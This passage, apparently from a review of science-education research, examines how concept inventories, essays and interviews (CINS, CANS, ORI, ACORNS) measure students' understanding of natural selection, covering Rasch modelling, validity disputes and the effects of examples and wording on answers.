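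where *a* is the student's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. When *a* − *d* = 1, exp(1) is about 2.72, so *P* is 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. A student one unit below the question has a chance of about 0.27. The units are called logits.

No other number enters the formula, so the model doesn't account for guessing and assumes that all questions separate students equally well. Researchers check these assumptions by looking for unexpected answers. A student two logits above a question has an 88% chance of getting it right. In one common fit statistic, a right answer from that student counts as about 0.14 and a wrong one as about 7.4, and the expected average over many such students is 1. An average well above 1 means there are too many unexpected answers, such as lucky guesses by weak students or slips by strong ones. An average well below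 1 means the answers are more predictable than they should be under the model.

When Nehm and Schonfeld applied the model to the CINS, the test as a whole fitted well, but questions 1, 5 and 13 did not. Question 1 also had one of the two lowest discrimination values, so it may need rewriting. Question 13 had the highest discrimination of the 20 questions, and probably fitted poorly because it separated students more sharply than the model allows, which few teachers would consider a fault.

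A more flexible alternative is the three-parameter model, whose formula appears in Han, in *Fixing c Parameter in 3PLM*. With the symbols changed to match those above, it is

*P* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × exp(*s*(*a* − *d*)) / (1 + exp(*s*(*a* − *d*)))

*g* sets a floor on the chance of a right answer, for students who know nothing and might guess, and *s* sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. With *g* = 0 and *s* = 1, the formula becomes the Rasch model. If *g* is 0.25 and *s* is 1, a student three logits below the question has a 29% chance of a right answer, compared with 5% under the Rasch model. Han argues that statistical methods must allow for guessing, partly because instructors on test-preparation courses may tell people to guess rather than leave a blank. In a concept inventory, however, a student with a misconception has no need to guess. A floor of 25% would have been too high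 for the CINS question that only 14.5% of students answered correctly.

Kalinowski and his co-authors (2016) used the three-parameter model for the CANS, and added or removed parameters to best fit the answers. Researchers who prefer the Rasch model instead revise the question or collect new data when the answers do not fit. The three-parameter model needs more students because it can require estimating 72 parameters for 24 questions, compared with 24 under the Rasch model. The CANS developers had a sample of 218 students.

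According to Kalinowski and his co-authors, the CANS estimated students' understanding very well, and its reliability was substantially higher than that of the Force Concept Inventory. Eighteen of the 24 questions fitted a single dimension, while the other six (4, 6, 12, 13, 18 and 20) fitted it poorly. Questions 12 and 20 fitted better when the five concept categories were analysed separately, but the other four did not. The sample was too small to show whether the test measured one thing or several.

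### The CANS over 14 semesters

*Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* covers 14 semesters of one introductory biology course at an American research university. Students took the test online in their own time, once in the first two weeks of the semester and again after the last class, and received credit for a good-faith effort. Zuckerman and Sbeglia removed students with a perfect score on the first test and anyone who spent less than ten minutes on the survey. They used the Rasch model to analyse the remaining 12,876 responses, 6,500 from before the course and 6,376 from after it.

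Reliability was between 0.78 and 0.81, above the usual minimum of 0.70. At the end of the course, 19 of the 24 questions fitted the statistical model acceptably. Questions 6, 12 and 20 drew too many unexpected answers both before and after the course, and in the first test questions 6 and 12 did so often enough to make the whole measurement worse. After the course, answers to questions 5 and 19 were too predictable, because they are the same question about an animal and a plant, so the answer to one largely predicts the answer to the other.

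| Question | What it asks | Result in the large sample | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 19 | The same problem for an animal and a plant | Answers too predictable after the course | None, since the pair is useful for comparing examples |
| 6 | What life is like for anteaters in a reserve | 29% correct after the course | Remove the issue of observation, or drop the question |
| 12 | Which graph shows how a whale population would grow | 37% correct after the course, slightly fewer than before | Remove the unrelated skill, or drop the question |
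| 13 | Why whales differ in swimming speed | Good fit, but almost no change after teaching | Replace "different genes" with "different alleles" |
| 20 | What part chance plays in producing seedlings | Harder after the course, relative to students' ability | Explain what a seedling is |

*Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* also compares these results with those of 2016, and questions 6, 12 and 20 fail in both. Because the two sets of results come from different samples and different models, this is good evidence that the problem is with the questions and not with one group of students.

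The reason for the poor fit is less certain. Question 6 is about competition and question 12 is about exponential growth. Zuckerman and Sbeglia argue that natural selection can occur without either, so both questions may measure something else. The course also did not explicitly teach how these two ideas bear on evolution, which could explain why students made so little progress on them. But Mayr's version of Darwin's argument begins with these ideas, and the CANS developers included them deliberately. Poor fit shows that answers to these two questions follow a different pattern from answers to the rest, but it cannot settle whether an understanding of natural selection should include competition.

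The questions also cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Under the Rasch model, a question gives the most information about students whose ability matches its difficulty, and less than half as much about students two logits away. Most CANS questions lie near the middle of the range, so the test measures the weakest and strongest students imprecisely. The mutation and inheritance categories particularly need harder questions. The CINS has a similar gap, as nearly 15% of Nehm and Schonfeld's biology majors had an ability above the difficulty of its hardest question.

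Zuckerman and Sbeglia looked for hidden dimensions by checking for patterns in what remained of the answers after the Rasch model had accounted for ability. If the test measures one thing, there should be no pattern, but they found one with a strength of 2.34, and values over 2 suggest a further dimension. The pattern did not match the five concept categories, except perhaps for mutation and selection. Near-duplicates such as questions 5 and 19 might explain part of it, since students' answers to them agree for reasons beyond general ability. A five-dimension model fitted the end-of-course answers better than a one-dimension model, but its fit statistics for single questions changed from run to run. None of the five categories was reliable enough to use as a separate test. A teacher can therefore defend using the total score, with some reservations, but should not report separate marks for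 variation or inheritance.

The average score rose during the course from 10.9 to 15.3 out of 24, or from 45% to 64%. In the 2016 study it had risen from 47% to 71%. On the Rasch scale the average student moved from −0.20 to 0.72, which raises the chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 from 45% to 67%. The effect size was large and varied little between semesters. But there was no comparison group, and students saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test.

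The selection questions were the hardest on average and the mutation questions the easiest. This is nearly the reverse of the CINS results, where the origin of variation was among the hardest topics. The students and courses differed, but the contrast suggests that a few questions about a concept aren't enough to show that it is hard.

At the start of the course, male students scored higher than female and non-binary students, and White students scored higher than Asian, Black and Hispanic students. Sex explained only about 3% of the variation in scores, and race only about 4%. All these groups gained similar amounts, so the gaps remained at the end. Students who had already taken a biology course also started ahead, but the others gained more and partly caught up.

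Groups of students may score differently without differing in knowledge. One way to check is to test whether each question is equally hard for students of equal ability from different groups, but the study's four checks on the quality of the CANS did not include this test. Its analysis of group differences also left out whether students were still learning English, although the survey collected this information. Each CANS question belongs to a set with an introductory passage, so reading speed or vocabulary could account for part of the difference in scores.

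### Whether a diagnostic test needs to discriminate

Anderson and two colleagues defended the CINS in 2010 as a diagnostic test, which suggests an answer to complaints about low discrimination. A question that nearly everyone misses does little to distinguish stronger students from weaker ones, but a teacher looking for misconceptions can still use it to decide what to cover.

The table of CINS results partly supports this defence. Question 16 has a discrimination of only 0.18, but 89 of the 100 students answered it correctly, so the figure could not have exceeded 0.22 even if all 11 wrong answers had come from the lower half of the class. Questions 2, 3 and 18 are also easy, which largely explains their low discrimination. Question 1, however, had 71 right answers and could have reached 0.58, but it reached only 0.14. Students who did well on the rest of the test were hardly better at it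 than students who did badly. Questions 6, 10 and 11 also fall well short of what they could have reached.

A question with a low figure can still help a teacher find a misconception. Even in the upper half of the class, 58% missed Question 6, whose wrong options all describe mutations as a response to needs or surroundings. If they read the question properly, many students who know the rest of the theory still hold this misconception.

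A diagnosis has to separate students who hold a misconception from those who do not. Discrimination measures this only indirectly, because it compares each question with the total score. A better check would be whether a student who explains on one question that organisms change because they need to gives the same explanation on another. The defence is a good reason not to require every question to have high discrimination, but a diagnosis still depends on that kind of consistency.

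The defence is also stronger for classes than for individuals. An error of 9.3 percentage points in one student's score shrinks to about 0.9 points in the average of 100 students, because chance errors mostly cancel out. A badly worded question misleads many students in the same direction, so averaging over a larger class does not remove the error it causes.

### The reason behind an answer

Most of these analyses score each answer only as right or wrong. Battisti also examined which wrong options students at different levels chose. Students with an average understanding favoured the options in which organisms change because they need or want to, or pass on traits they have acquired. This is more useful to a teacher than a percentage correct, but it doesn't show why students chose those options.

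More complex models do not remove the problem. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) describes two researchers who analyse the same test with different versions of the model. One concludes that the students guess and the other that they do not. Both versions can fit the answers, so the answers cannot be used to tell which conclusion is right.

In the first CANS test, 36% of students said in question 6 that it is impossible to know what the anteaters' life is like without observing them. Some may never have thought about competition, but others may have applied what they had learned about scientific evidence, which Zuckerman and Sbeglia consider arguably legitimate reasoning. Question 13 has a similar flaw. Its official answer includes the statement that each whale has different genes, whereas members of a species mostly have different versions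 of the same genes. A student who rejected the official answer for that reason would score zero, the same as a student who knew no genetics.

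## How test scores compare with interviews and essays

An interviewer can ask students why they gave an answer, which a right-or-wrong score doesn't show. Researchers therefore often treat interviews as the standard and judge a written test by how closely its scores match the interview results.

An interview by Nehm and Schonfeld shows how follow-up questions can clarify an ambiguous answer. Asked why DDT no longer kills many mosquitoes, a student replied that they had "developed some kind of resistance" and passed it on. In an essay, those words could be read as a loose description of selection. When the interviewer asked how this would happen, the student recalled a man on television who had injected himself with small doses of snake venom until a bite no longer harmed him. When asked about the man's children, the student thought they would have a little resistance too, more than other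 children their age, which showed a belief that acquired traits are inherited. Another student also spoke of a mosquito "developing resistance", but explained under questioning that the population already had a lot of genetic variability. The raters judged this student's understanding to be accurate.

Interviews can also mislead. Later in the first conversation, the interviewer asked whether the surviving mosquitoes had been different before DDT was invented or had become different when exposed to it. The question contains the correct answer, and another student might have taken the hint. Each follow-up also gives students another chance to mention an idea, so scores can be higher when the student is talkative or the interviewer is patient. Raters still have to interpret what students say, and the students who volunteer may not be typical of their class.

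### The seven interviews behind the CINS

Anderson, Fisher and Norman relied mainly on interviews with seven students to validate the CINS in 2002. They counted each student's correct and incorrect statements and compared the resulting score with the student's test score. The published scores have a correlation of about 0.88, but with only seven students, the 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true correlation) runs from about 0.38 to 0.98. The interval also assumes a random sample, but these students had volunteered.

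The correlation is higher than the reliability of the CINS would suggest. Random error in a test limits how closely its scores can match any other measure. Reliability was 0.64 at best in the two trial classes, and a test with that reliability should correlate at no more than about 0.80 (the square root of 0.64) even with a perfect measure of understanding. The seven students may have varied more than those classes did, or the high correlation may be due to chance.

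Nehm and Schonfeld also objected to how Anderson and colleagues described the results. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2002 that all seven students understood natural selection accurately, but by Nehm and Schonfeld's reading, three had failing interview scores and four had failing CINS scores. Anderson and colleagues also called the students non-majors in one place and biology majors in another. The low scores do not weaken the correlation, since a validation study needs both weak and strong students. The inconsistency about the students' majors matters more, because it leaves unclear which group of students the evidence applies to.

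### One class, three measures

Nehm and Schonfeld's own study was much larger. The 100 biology majors whose CINS answers they analysed also wrote the ORI essays. They attended a city university where most students belonged to minority groups, were in their second semester and had finished the lessons on evolution. Eighteen of them volunteered for interviews of about 25 minutes. These volunteers did slightly better than the whole class, averaging 66% on the CINS against 63%, and 80 against 74 on the ORI's composite score. Another 82 students, in a second class, took only the ORI because their instructor did not have time for both tests.

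The interview had four questions. Two were Bishop and Anderson's questions about mosquitoes and seals, one was question 13 of the CINS, and the last was the ORI question about blind cave salamanders. Raters who had not seen the test scores gave each interview a 1 for a clearly accurate account without misconceptions, a −1 for a clearly faulty one, or a 0 if the evidence was ambiguous. When two raters scored ten of the interviews again, their scores correlated at 0.96.

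Interview scores correlated at 0.74 with the ORI composite and 0.68 with the CINS. With 18 students, the confidence intervals are roughly 0.42 to 0.90 and 0.31 to 0.87, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either test as a substitute for the interview. The two written tests correlated at 0.58 with each other across all 100 students.

Nehm and Schonfeld also gave the 18 volunteers ten questions about rocks from New York State school exams. If students did well on the CINS only because they were good at multiple-choice tests, they should have done well on the rock questions too. The correlations between the rock test and the measures of natural selection ranged from −0.30 to 0.19, and none was statistically significant. In a group this small, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.47 to be significant on the usual two-sided test, so the result rules out only a strong link.

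### Agreement on key concepts

Nehm and Schonfeld reported excellent agreement on key concepts because all seven concepts on their list appeared in the CINS answers, the essays and the interviews. One student in a class of 100 is enough for a concept to count as appearing, so their figures for how often each concept appeared are more informative.

| Concept | CINS answers correct | Essays, same class | Essays, second class | Interviews |
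|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation and its origin | 59% | 61% | 90% | 82% |
| Heritable variation | 62% | 71% | 54% | 94% |
| Change in populations | 40% | 51% | 35% | 65% |
| Differential survival | 82% | 74% | 91% | 59% |
| Limited resources | 71% | 42% | 84% | 24% |
| Limited survival | 75% | 9% | 44% | 29% |
| Biotic potential | 65% | 18% | 34% | 12% |
| Population stability | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
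| Origin of species | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The interview percentages fit a group of 17 students, not 18, so they probably exclude one student. Nehm and Schonfeld warned that the CINS may overestimate working knowledge. The table supports this warning for ideas about how populations grow and what limits them, but the CINS figures are lower than the interview figures for variation, inheritance and change in populations.

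Ranking the first seven concepts from most to least common gives a correlation of about 0.68 between essays and interviews from the same class, but −0.5 between the CINS and interviews. Concepts that many students got right on the CINS therefore tended to be ones that few mentioned in interviews. Seven concepts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a teacher would clearly reach different conclusions from the CINS and from interviews about which ideas a class is missing.

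The essays are also an inconsistent standard. In their essays, 9% of students in one class and 44% in the other included limited survival, although both classes took the same course at the same university and answered the same questions.

### Disagreement on misconceptions

The three methods differed more on misconceptions. Nehm and Schonfeld listed 31 of them and counted how often each occurred in the class of 100. The table shows the three most common under each method and one other that the CINS cannot detect.

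| Misconception | CINS | ORI essays | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms become a new species because they need, want or try to | 92 | 21 | 4 |
| Mutations happen because an organism needs, wants or tries to change | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| Organisms can always get what they need to survive | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Use and disuse | 24 | 52 | 8 |
| Inheritance of acquired traits | 10 | 27 | 8 |
| Other senses sharpen to replace a lost one | No such option | 17 | 8 |
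| The environment directly causes the change | No such option | 15 | 2 |
| All 31 misconceptions | 730 | 167 | 38 |

A teacher who used the CINS would conclude that the class most needed help with explanations based on need, while one who used the essays would start with use and disuse. The interviews agreed closely with the essays. Interviewees expressed only eight misconceptions, all of which were among the ten most common in the essays. Nehm and Schonfeld took the interviews as support for the essays and reported that the ten most common misconceptions were the same in both, but the ninth and tenth in the interview ranking were ideas that no interviewee mentioned.

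Part of the disagreement comes from the questions. Ten wrong options on the CINS say that organisms or mutations respond to needs or wishes, but only two express use and disuse, and two more express the inheritance of acquired traits. On average, about 21 students chose each option about need, and 12 chose each option about use and disuse. Students still chose need more often, but the difference per option is much smaller than the difference in totals. The CINS also counts every wrong answer as a misconception, even when the student guessed.

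The ORI is uneven in the opposite direction, because its salamander question prompts students to write about disuse. In the class of 100, 66% used at least one misconception in answering it, compared with 16% to 42% on the other four questions. Hardly anyone would write about sharper hearing or smell unless asked about lost sight. Some of the agreement between essays and interviews arises because the interviewers asked the salamander question too.

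Despite these differences, Nehm and Schonfeld called both tests valid and generally reliable, and excellent replacements for interviews. They recommended a revised CINS for measuring key concepts and a revised ORI for misconceptions, until someone developed a better test. They could score and analyse about 100 CINS tests in an hour, while the same number of essays took more than 20 hours. They also warned that students who dislike writing may leave out ideas they know, and that the different questions alone might explain why the tests disagreed.

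### The dispute over what the CINS can diagnose

Anderson, Fisher and a new co-author, Smith, defended the CINS in the *Journal of Research in Science Teaching* in 2010. Nehm and Schonfeld (2010) replied that all the methods they had studied had strengths and weaknesses, and accused the defenders of treating the CINS as sacrosanct. Because Nehm and Schonfeld were opponents, their quotations and summary of the defence may not do justice to its best arguments.

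The broadest disagreement is over Nehm and Schonfeld's objection that multiple-choice questions cannot show when a student holds a mixture of scientific ideas and misconceptions. One student in the 2008 study correctly wrote that faster cheetahs survived, but also wrote that they had positioned their legs in a way that became an "environmentally controlled mutation". On a multiple-choice question, this student might pick the right option and appear to have no misconception, or pick a wrong one and appear not to know about survival.

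The 2008 study did not establish that the CINS misdiagnoses some students, although the counter-reply says it did. Nehm and Schonfeld mostly compared class totals, and did not check whether students who chose a need-based option also explained evolution by need in their essays. They did find that students with more wrong CINS answers used a wider range of misconceptions in their essays, with a correlation of 0.42. A correlation this modest is compatible with considerable misdiagnosis, but forced choice need not be the cause, because the two tests also differed in their examples and topics, as the 2008 article acknowledged.

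The argument is still a good reason to change the format. Nehm and Schonfeld suggest multiple-choice options that express mixed explanations, so the cheetah student could find one close to what they believe. They also suggest analysing patterns across carefully matched questions and using computers to look for ideas in written answers.

A related objection is that the CINS tests fragments of the theory and doesn't measure whether students can put them together. A student could know that mutations occur, that traits are inherited and that some animals survive better than others, and still think mutations arise because the animals need them. But the usual ORI score, which is based on counts of ideas, doesn't measure this either.

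Counting the key concepts in an essay can give a misleading picture of the student's understanding. In one essay about blind cave salamanders, a student attributed the blindness to genetic drift and added, "Since the cave is dark the mutation did not hinder their survival." That describes a mutation with no effect on survival, yet the article lists selective survival among the key concepts in the answer. Unlike a multiple-choice answer, an essay lets a careful reader see how a student connects ideas, but the scorer has to judge the whole explanation, as the interview raters did with their scores of −1, 0 and 1. CINS scores correlated with those overall judgements at 0.68, so recognising the key concepts and connecting them seem to be related to some extent.

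### Population stability and what silence means

In the 2008 study, an average of 67% of students correctly answered the two CINS questions on population stability, the idea that most populations stay roughly the same size. None of the same students mentioned the idea in an essay or interview. According to the counter-reply, Anderson, Fisher and Smith had complained that there was no evidence that the CINS overestimates knowledge. Nehm and Schonfeld offered this gap of nearly 70 percentage points as evidence that it does.

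According to the same counter-reply, Nehm had given the ORI questions to ten experts on evolution, and none of them mentioned population stability either. This undercuts the argument, because if leaving the idea out showed that students did not understand it, the same would be true of the experts. More likely, both groups left it out because the essay questions ask how a trait evolved, such as speed in cheetahs or blindness in salamanders, which can be explained without discussing population size.

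The test probably still overestimates understanding somewhat. If students who did not know the answer guessed evenly among four options, an average of 67% correct would mean that about 56% knew it. Others may have recognised a sensible statement that they could not have produced or explained. The essays cannot show how many did so, so an interviewer would have to ask directly what usually happens to the size of a population over many years, and why.

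Limited survival allows a better comparison of the methods because some students did mention it. It appeared in 9% of the essays and 29% of the interviews, compared with 75% of CINS answers. Follow-up questions may have drawn out knowledge that students had left out of their essays, although five interviewees are too few to be sure. When a student leaves out an idea, a teacher learns that the student did not think it worth using in that explanation. This matters much more if the idea is essential to a good explanation, as variation is.

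Researchers also disagree about whether the test should cover population stability. Those in favor cited Mayr, who counted it among Darwin's five facts. Nehm and Schonfeld reply that several other experts do not list it as essential to natural selection, and that Mayr never said it should be part of a diagnostic test.

A numerical example supports leaving population stability out of a test of how selection works. Suppose 24 dark butterflies leave 72 young while 96 light ones leave 192. The population more than doubles, from 120 to 264, yet the dark share rises from 20% to about 27%, so selection has occurred without a stable population. Stability does matter for Darwin's argument that individuals must struggle to survive. Teachers who want students to follow that argument have a good reason to ask about it, but it would be a mistake to report a right answer as knowledge of the mechanism of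 selection.

### The blind salamander

Anderson, Fisher and Smith also criticised the salamander question, which the ORI took from Bishop and Anderson. It tells students that cave salamanders have eyes that do not work, and asks how a biologist would explain their evolution from ancestors that could see. According to Nehm and Schonfeld, the three critics thought that the wording promoted faulty ideas and that it was misleading to suggest something as complex as sight could disappear entirely after a short time in a cave.

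The counter-reply is better supported on the biology. Scientific journals use the name "blind cave salamander", and some species have only remnants of eyes or none. More than 100 species of cave fish are blind or have reduced eyes, and complex features can be lost in less than 10,000 years. The question also doesn't specify a short time.

Even an accurate question can prompt mistakes. The words "not functional" may lead students to think about what eyes are for, and then about disuse. The high rate of misconceptions on this question could mean that it reveals beliefs the other questions miss, or that it leads students to improvise a bad explanation. Darwin blamed disuse for the blindness of other cave animals, but thought natural selection had enlarged the eyes of a cave rat. His mixed account suggests that the difficulty is partly in explaining the loss of a trait, not only in the wording.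 If the question does prompt mistakes, it would have done so in the interviews too, making the ORI look more accurate than it is.

### Later comparisons with interviews

Later studies replaced the ORI with ACORNS. Beggrow and Nehm (2012), in *Students' Mental Models of Evolutionary Causation*, tested and interviewed 55 biology majors, some near the start of their degree and others near the end. The students took the CINS and wrote answers to four ACORNS questions about mice losing claws, lilies losing petals, snails gaining teeth and grapes gaining tendrils.

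| Compared with the interviews | ACORNS | CINS score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of key concepts | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Number of misconceptions | 0.55 | −0.16 |

The CINS correlation for misconceptions should be negative, because students with higher scores should have fewer of them, but −0.16 is so weak that a student's CINS score barely predicted how many misconceptions the student would express in an interview. With 55 students, the difference between 0.57 and 0.40 could easily be chance, but the larger difference in how well the tests predicted misconceptions is unlikely to be. Part of the explanation may be that the CINS score counts right answers on all ten concepts, while ACORNS scorers count misconceptions directly.

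The interviews averaged 22 minutes and the written test 11. Students mentioned more ideas in the interviews but not different ones. This suggests that students leave some ideas out of short written answers, but that those answers still give much the same picture of how a class thinks. The comparison provides little evidence about ideas that neither the written questions nor the interviewer brought up.

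*Assessing Scientific Practices Using Machine-Learning Methods* (Beggrow, Ha and colleagues, 2014) compared interviews with a multiple-choice test and computer-scored written explanations in 104 undergraduates. Interview scores correlated at 0.35 with the multiple-choice test and 0.63 with the explanations. Squaring these correlations shows that the multiple-choice test accounts for about 12% of the variation in interview scores and the explanations for about 40%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference in a sample of this size. Beggrow and colleagues concluded that the computer-scored explanations were a more valid measure of understanding than the multiple-choice test.

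Part of that advantage probably comes from the similarity between the interviews and the written test. In the 2012 study, two of the four interview questions also appeared on the written test, and the other two had the same form. Both the interviews and the test asked students to explain the evolution of a trait in their own words, and scorers looked for similar ideas. Students who like to give long explanations would tend to do well on both, whatever their understanding. The CINS, by contrast, includes several questions about population growth, which students have little reason to discuss when explaining how a snail species evolved teeth. If the 2014 interviews followed the same plan, they favoured the written explanations for the same reason.

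The 2008 results fit this explanation. That interview included one question from the CINS and one from the ORI, and the correlations were much closer, at 0.68 for the CINS and 0.74 for the essays. But 18 students are too few to show that the mix of questions made the difference. A fairer comparison would be to interview half of a class about the CINS passages and the other half about ACORNS examples, with the same raters judging both. If explanations still matched the interviews about the CINS passages better, the similarity between tasks could not be the whole reason.

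How much the similarity matters depends on what a teacher wants to know. Beggrow and colleagues were interested in explanation as a scientific skill, and a test of that skill should resemble the task of explaining. A teacher who wants to know whether students understand why populations stop growing would learn little from an ACORNS answer or from an interview that asks only how a trait evolved.

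## How answers change with the example, the wording and the testing conditions

An interview and an essay can agree closely and still give a partial picture of what a student thinks, because both may ask about the same few examples. Suppose a first-year student answers two of the ORI questions. This is the student's (invented) explanation of how cheetahs came to run fast:

> Some cheetahs were born a bit faster than the others because of their genes. They caught more prey, so they lived longer and had more cubs, and the cubs were fast too.

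The same student then explains how cave salamanders lost their sight:

> It is dark in the cave, so the salamanders had no use for their eyes. The eyes got weaker every generation because they weren't using them, and in the end they stopped working.

A scorer would find variation, heredity and differential survival in the first answer, and no misconceptions. The second answer contains one misconception, use and disuse, and no scientific ideas. The ideas in the first answer are enough to explain the second case as well. Some salamanders inherited poorer eyes, which did them no harm in a dark cave and may have helped, since eyes take energy to grow and maintain. A teacher would conclude that this student understood natural selection after asking only about cheetahs, but not after asking only about salamanders.

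### Why experts are more consistent than beginners

An expert sees the two questions as the same problem with different animals. Psychologists call details such as the species and the trait "surface features" and distinguish them from the underlying structure, which here is variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. The distinction became well known through a study in which beginners sorted physics problems by the objects in them, such as pendulums and inclines, while experts sorted them by principles such as the conservation of energy. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer warn in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat this result often fail because it depends heavily on which problems people sort.

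In one study, 25 undergraduates and ten biologists sorted ten cards with biology questions on them. 80% of the biologists, but only 40% of the students, separated questions about evolution from questions about how a body works. Nearly half of the students put questions involving humans in a separate group, which none of the biologists did.

Both groups also answered four written questions, on resistant bacteria, cheetahs, blind salamanders and how to speed up evolution. Seven of the ten biologists used differential survival in at least three answers, compared with 36% of the students. The biologists averaged 0.2 different misconceptions across the four answers, while the students averaged 1.44. The groups differed reliably in misconceptions on every question except the one about salamanders.

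The students' mistakes were inconsistent too, as no student used the same misconception in three or more of the four answers. Researchers disagree about whether students have a stable model of evolution or improvise from whatever ideas each example brings to mind. These results favour improvisation, because a student who firmly believed that need drives change could have applied that belief to bacteria, cheetahs and salamanders alike. But four short answers cannot rule out a stable belief, because people do not always mention ideas they hold.

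### Gaining a trait and losing one

In *Item feature effects in evolution assessment*, Nehm and Ha (2011) analysed 1,200 explanations by biology majors. Questions about losing a trait drew more misconceptions than questions about gaining one. This was true for both plants and animals, and for comparisons both within and between species. Students also used fewer key concepts when explaining a loss. Questions about differences between species drew more misconceptions than questions about differences within a species, so a small change in wording can change the result. In *Measuring evolution learning*, Sbeglia and Nehm (2022) report that undergraduates in China, Germany, Korea and Indonesia also find the loss of a trait especially hard to explain.

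*Effects of situated learning and clarification of misconceptions on contextual reasoning* reports average misconception scores on ACORNS questions of about 0.9 for gaining a trait and 1.3 to 1.4 for losing one. This average gap is modest, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference could still be large for some students, like the one in the invented example.

Trait loss may be harder to explain because selection is usually described as the spread of a useful new trait. To explain a loss, students must see why individuals without the trait did as well as those with it, or better. "Use it or lose it" is a more familiar idea and is roughly true of muscles within one lifetime.

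### Plants, animals and familiar species

For *Exploring the influence of plant and animal item contexts* (2016), Heredia, Furtak and Morrison wrote four pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in whether they named a plant or an animal. They analysed the answers of 709 students at three American high schools who had not yet studied evolution in their course. On average, students got 1.85 of the four animal questions right (46%) and 1.30 of the four plant questions (33%). The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect.

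| Topic | Correct, animal | Correct, plant | Wrong options that changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of fitness | 34% | 37% | "Strength": 43% for the animal, 23% for the plant; "long life": 19% and 30% |
| Genetic origin of traits (blue jay, prickly pear) | 40% | 24% | The environment causes genetic changes: 27% and 38% |
| How a trait changes (skunk, chili pepper) | 44% | 26% | The organism changed itself: 22% and 40% |
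| Variation in a population | About half | About half | No reliable difference |

Students did about equally well on the animal and plant questions about fitness, but they tended to think of a fit animal as strong and a fit plant as long-lived. The percentage correct is therefore not enough to diagnose their mistakes. A teacher who used only the animal question would prepare a lesson on strength and miss the mistake about lifespan.

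Heredia and her co-authors had expected students to credit animals more often than plants with changing themselves. Instead, students credited the chili pepper with this more often than the skunk. They suggest that students have watched plants change with the seasons and mistake this for evolution. However, each topic had only one plant and one animal, so the difference might be specific to chili peppers and skunks. Checking this would require several species of plants and animals.

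Answers also depend on how familiar the species is. Opfer, Nehm and Ha (2012), in *Cognitive foundations for science assessment design*, gave ACORNS questions to 320 students, who used key concepts most often when the question was about an animal or a familiar plant. Weaker students were the most affected by such surface features, as expected from research on expertise. The number of misconceptions did not differ between plants and animals or between familiar and unfamiliar species. Changing the species therefore seems mainly to affect whether students remember to use scientific ideas, while changing the question from trait gain to trait loss also brings out mistaken ideas.

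### Humans and cheetahs

Students may also answer differently when the question is about humans. *Students explain evolution by natural selection differently for humans versus nonhuman animals* describes 160 biology students who explained the evolution of one human trait and one cheetah trait at the start and end of a course. Their answers contained an average of 1.8 key concepts for cheetahs and 1.4 for humans.

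Most of this gap comes from one concept, limited resources. At the start of the course, students mentioned it in 62% of their answers about cheetahs and 24% of those about humans. At the end, the figures were 63% and 29%. This accounts for about 0.36 of the total gap of 0.4 concepts per answer. A question about a fast predator naturally makes students think of prey, so they may not have a different theory of human evolution.

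The students averaged 1.4 key concepts per answer before the semester-long course and 1.9 after it. Changing the example from humans to cheetahs raised the score by almost as much.

The wording of the trait also affected students' answers. Some students wrote about bones (the human heel or the cheetah's leg) and others about abilities (walking upright or running fast). Answers about abilities contained an average of 0.3 misconceptions, compared with 0.2 for bones.

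By contrast, Heredia and colleagues summarise a 2010 study by Nettle in which human examples drew more correct ideas about variation, and fewer misunderstandings, than animal ones. The cheetah study partly agrees, because variation was the one key concept that its students used slightly more often for humans than for cheetahs by the end of the course. People may find it easier to notice differences among humans than among cheetahs.

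Schwalbe, Salter and Momsen found that the example used did not affect students' reasoning in either of two biology courses, with 431 and 222 students. Their study, *Zombies vs. Plants*, looked for seven key principles in the students' explanations. This is a reason to check which examples matter for a particular group of students instead of assuming that every change will affect the scores.

### What a test with few species can miss

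The figures from Heredia and her co-authors give a rough idea of how much the choice of species could affect a class's score, even if the class's understanding stayed the same. Suppose a class would answer 46% of all possible animal questions correctly and 33% of all possible plant questions. It would score 46% on the CINS, which uses only finches, guppies and lizards, and 43% on the CANS, which has 18 questions about animals and six about cacti. It would score 39.5% on a test split evenly between animals and plants.

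The problem is worse when teachers measure learning with different examples before and after a course. If they ask about humans in January and cheetahs in May, the class will appear to have gained 0.4 key concepts even if students have learned nothing. Identical questions avoid this, but students may remember them. With ACORNS, a teacher can change only the species and the trait, as Sbeglia and Nehm did with orchids losing leaves, lilies losing petals and roses losing thorns.

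Researchers who use ACORNS also calculate a consistency score from pairs of answers, typically one about an animal gaining a trait and one about a plant losing a trait. Students get a 1 if both answers contain scientific ideas and neither contains a misconception, and a 0 otherwise. The student who understood the cheetahs but not the salamanders would get the same 0 as a student who gave mistaken answers to both, so a teacher who wants to help them needs to look at the separate answers.

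Adding more species makes a written test longer, and tired students may write less. The order of the questions could also affect the answers if one example influences how students think about the next. Sbeglia and Nehm cite earlier research on ACORNS that recommended using two questions with different surface features to limit both problems. In the comparison of humans and cheetahs, the order of the animals made no detectable difference. *Testing validity inferences for Genetic Drift Inventory scores using Rasch modeling* also found that a question's position made no substantial difference to its difficulty. Order therefore seems less important than the choice of examples, at least in short tests, but a teacher can still easily vary it between students.

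### Credit and timing

Students may also answer differently depending on what credit they get for taking the test. A teacher might give the final test as part of an exam or as a voluntary survey after the course, for ordinary marks or extra credit. If these choices affect how hard students try, scores could change without any change in understanding.

Sbeglia and Nehm studied both choices in two semesters of an introductory biology course with 1,434 students. The students answered ACORNS questions in the first week, during the final exam and in a voluntary test within two weeks after the exam. The analyses used answers from between 993 and 1,379 students about a plant losing a trait, and from between 488 and 685 about an animal gaining one. Each answer scored from 0 to 3, with one point for each key concept it included (variation, heredity and differential survival).

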